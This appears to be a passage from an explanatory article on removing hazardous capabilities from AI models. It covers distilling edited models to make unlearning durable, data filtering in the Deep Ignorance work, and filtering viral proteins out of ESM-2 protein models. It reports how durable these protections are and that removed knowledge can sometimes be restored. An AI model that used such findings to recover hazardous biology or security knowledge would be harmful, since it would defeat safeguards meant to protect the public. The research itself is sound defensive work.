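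A developer rarely has a perfect English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with edited teachers. They used three existing unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted skill in the original model, then distilled each result into a fresh student. The students lost the skill more durably than their teachers, and in some cases almost as durably as models trained without the unwanted data. The improvement depended on how well the teacher had been edited. In arithmetic, the best teacher solved 80 percent of the wanted problems and 1.3 percent of the unwanted ones, while the worst solved 62 and 6.8 percent, and its student improved less.

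Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues reduced it by starting from a damaged copy of the edited model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, from 0 for an intact copy to 1 for a complete restart. More damage made the loss of the unwanted ability more durable but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

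The method was less convincing on an existing general model. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, an open model. The removal became more durable, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 5 percent on average, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training.

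These results probably differ from the transfer of animal preferences between different models because of the amount of information involved. A liking for bears is a small shift that a few probabilities can convey, whereas Korean requires a vocabulary and grammar that a teacher's predictions about English text barely contain. Distilling into a fresh student is therefore better at keeping out a large body of knowledge than a simple preference.

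### Leaving data out from the start

A developer who trains the general model can also leave unwanted material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on potentially dangerous biology left language models with little of that knowledge, without affecting their general abilities. Extensive attempts to restore the knowledge failed.

Scientific models allow a more precise test, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of the ESM-2 design, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict hidden residues in protein sequences. Some models trained on the full database, and others on versions without viral proteins. The researchers then tested every model on both viral and non-viral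 proteins, a kind of test missing from the pruning experiments.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden residues in viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It also made them worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, though this effect was clear only in the two largest models. The correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.07 for the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.12 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Without filtering, larger models did better than smaller ones on both viral and non-viral proteins. Filtering preserved 99 percent of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only about 36 percent for viral ones.

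That remaining 36 percent shows that leaving out examples does not fully remove an ability. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model can learn part of what it needs from those that stay in the database. The loss was also uneven across virus families. One family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden residues, and some others showed almost no decline in the mutation tests.

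The loss could be reversed in these protein models, although this took more computation in larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues consider filtering the most durable protection yet developed for models whose weights anyone can download, but only compared with methods that developers apply after training.
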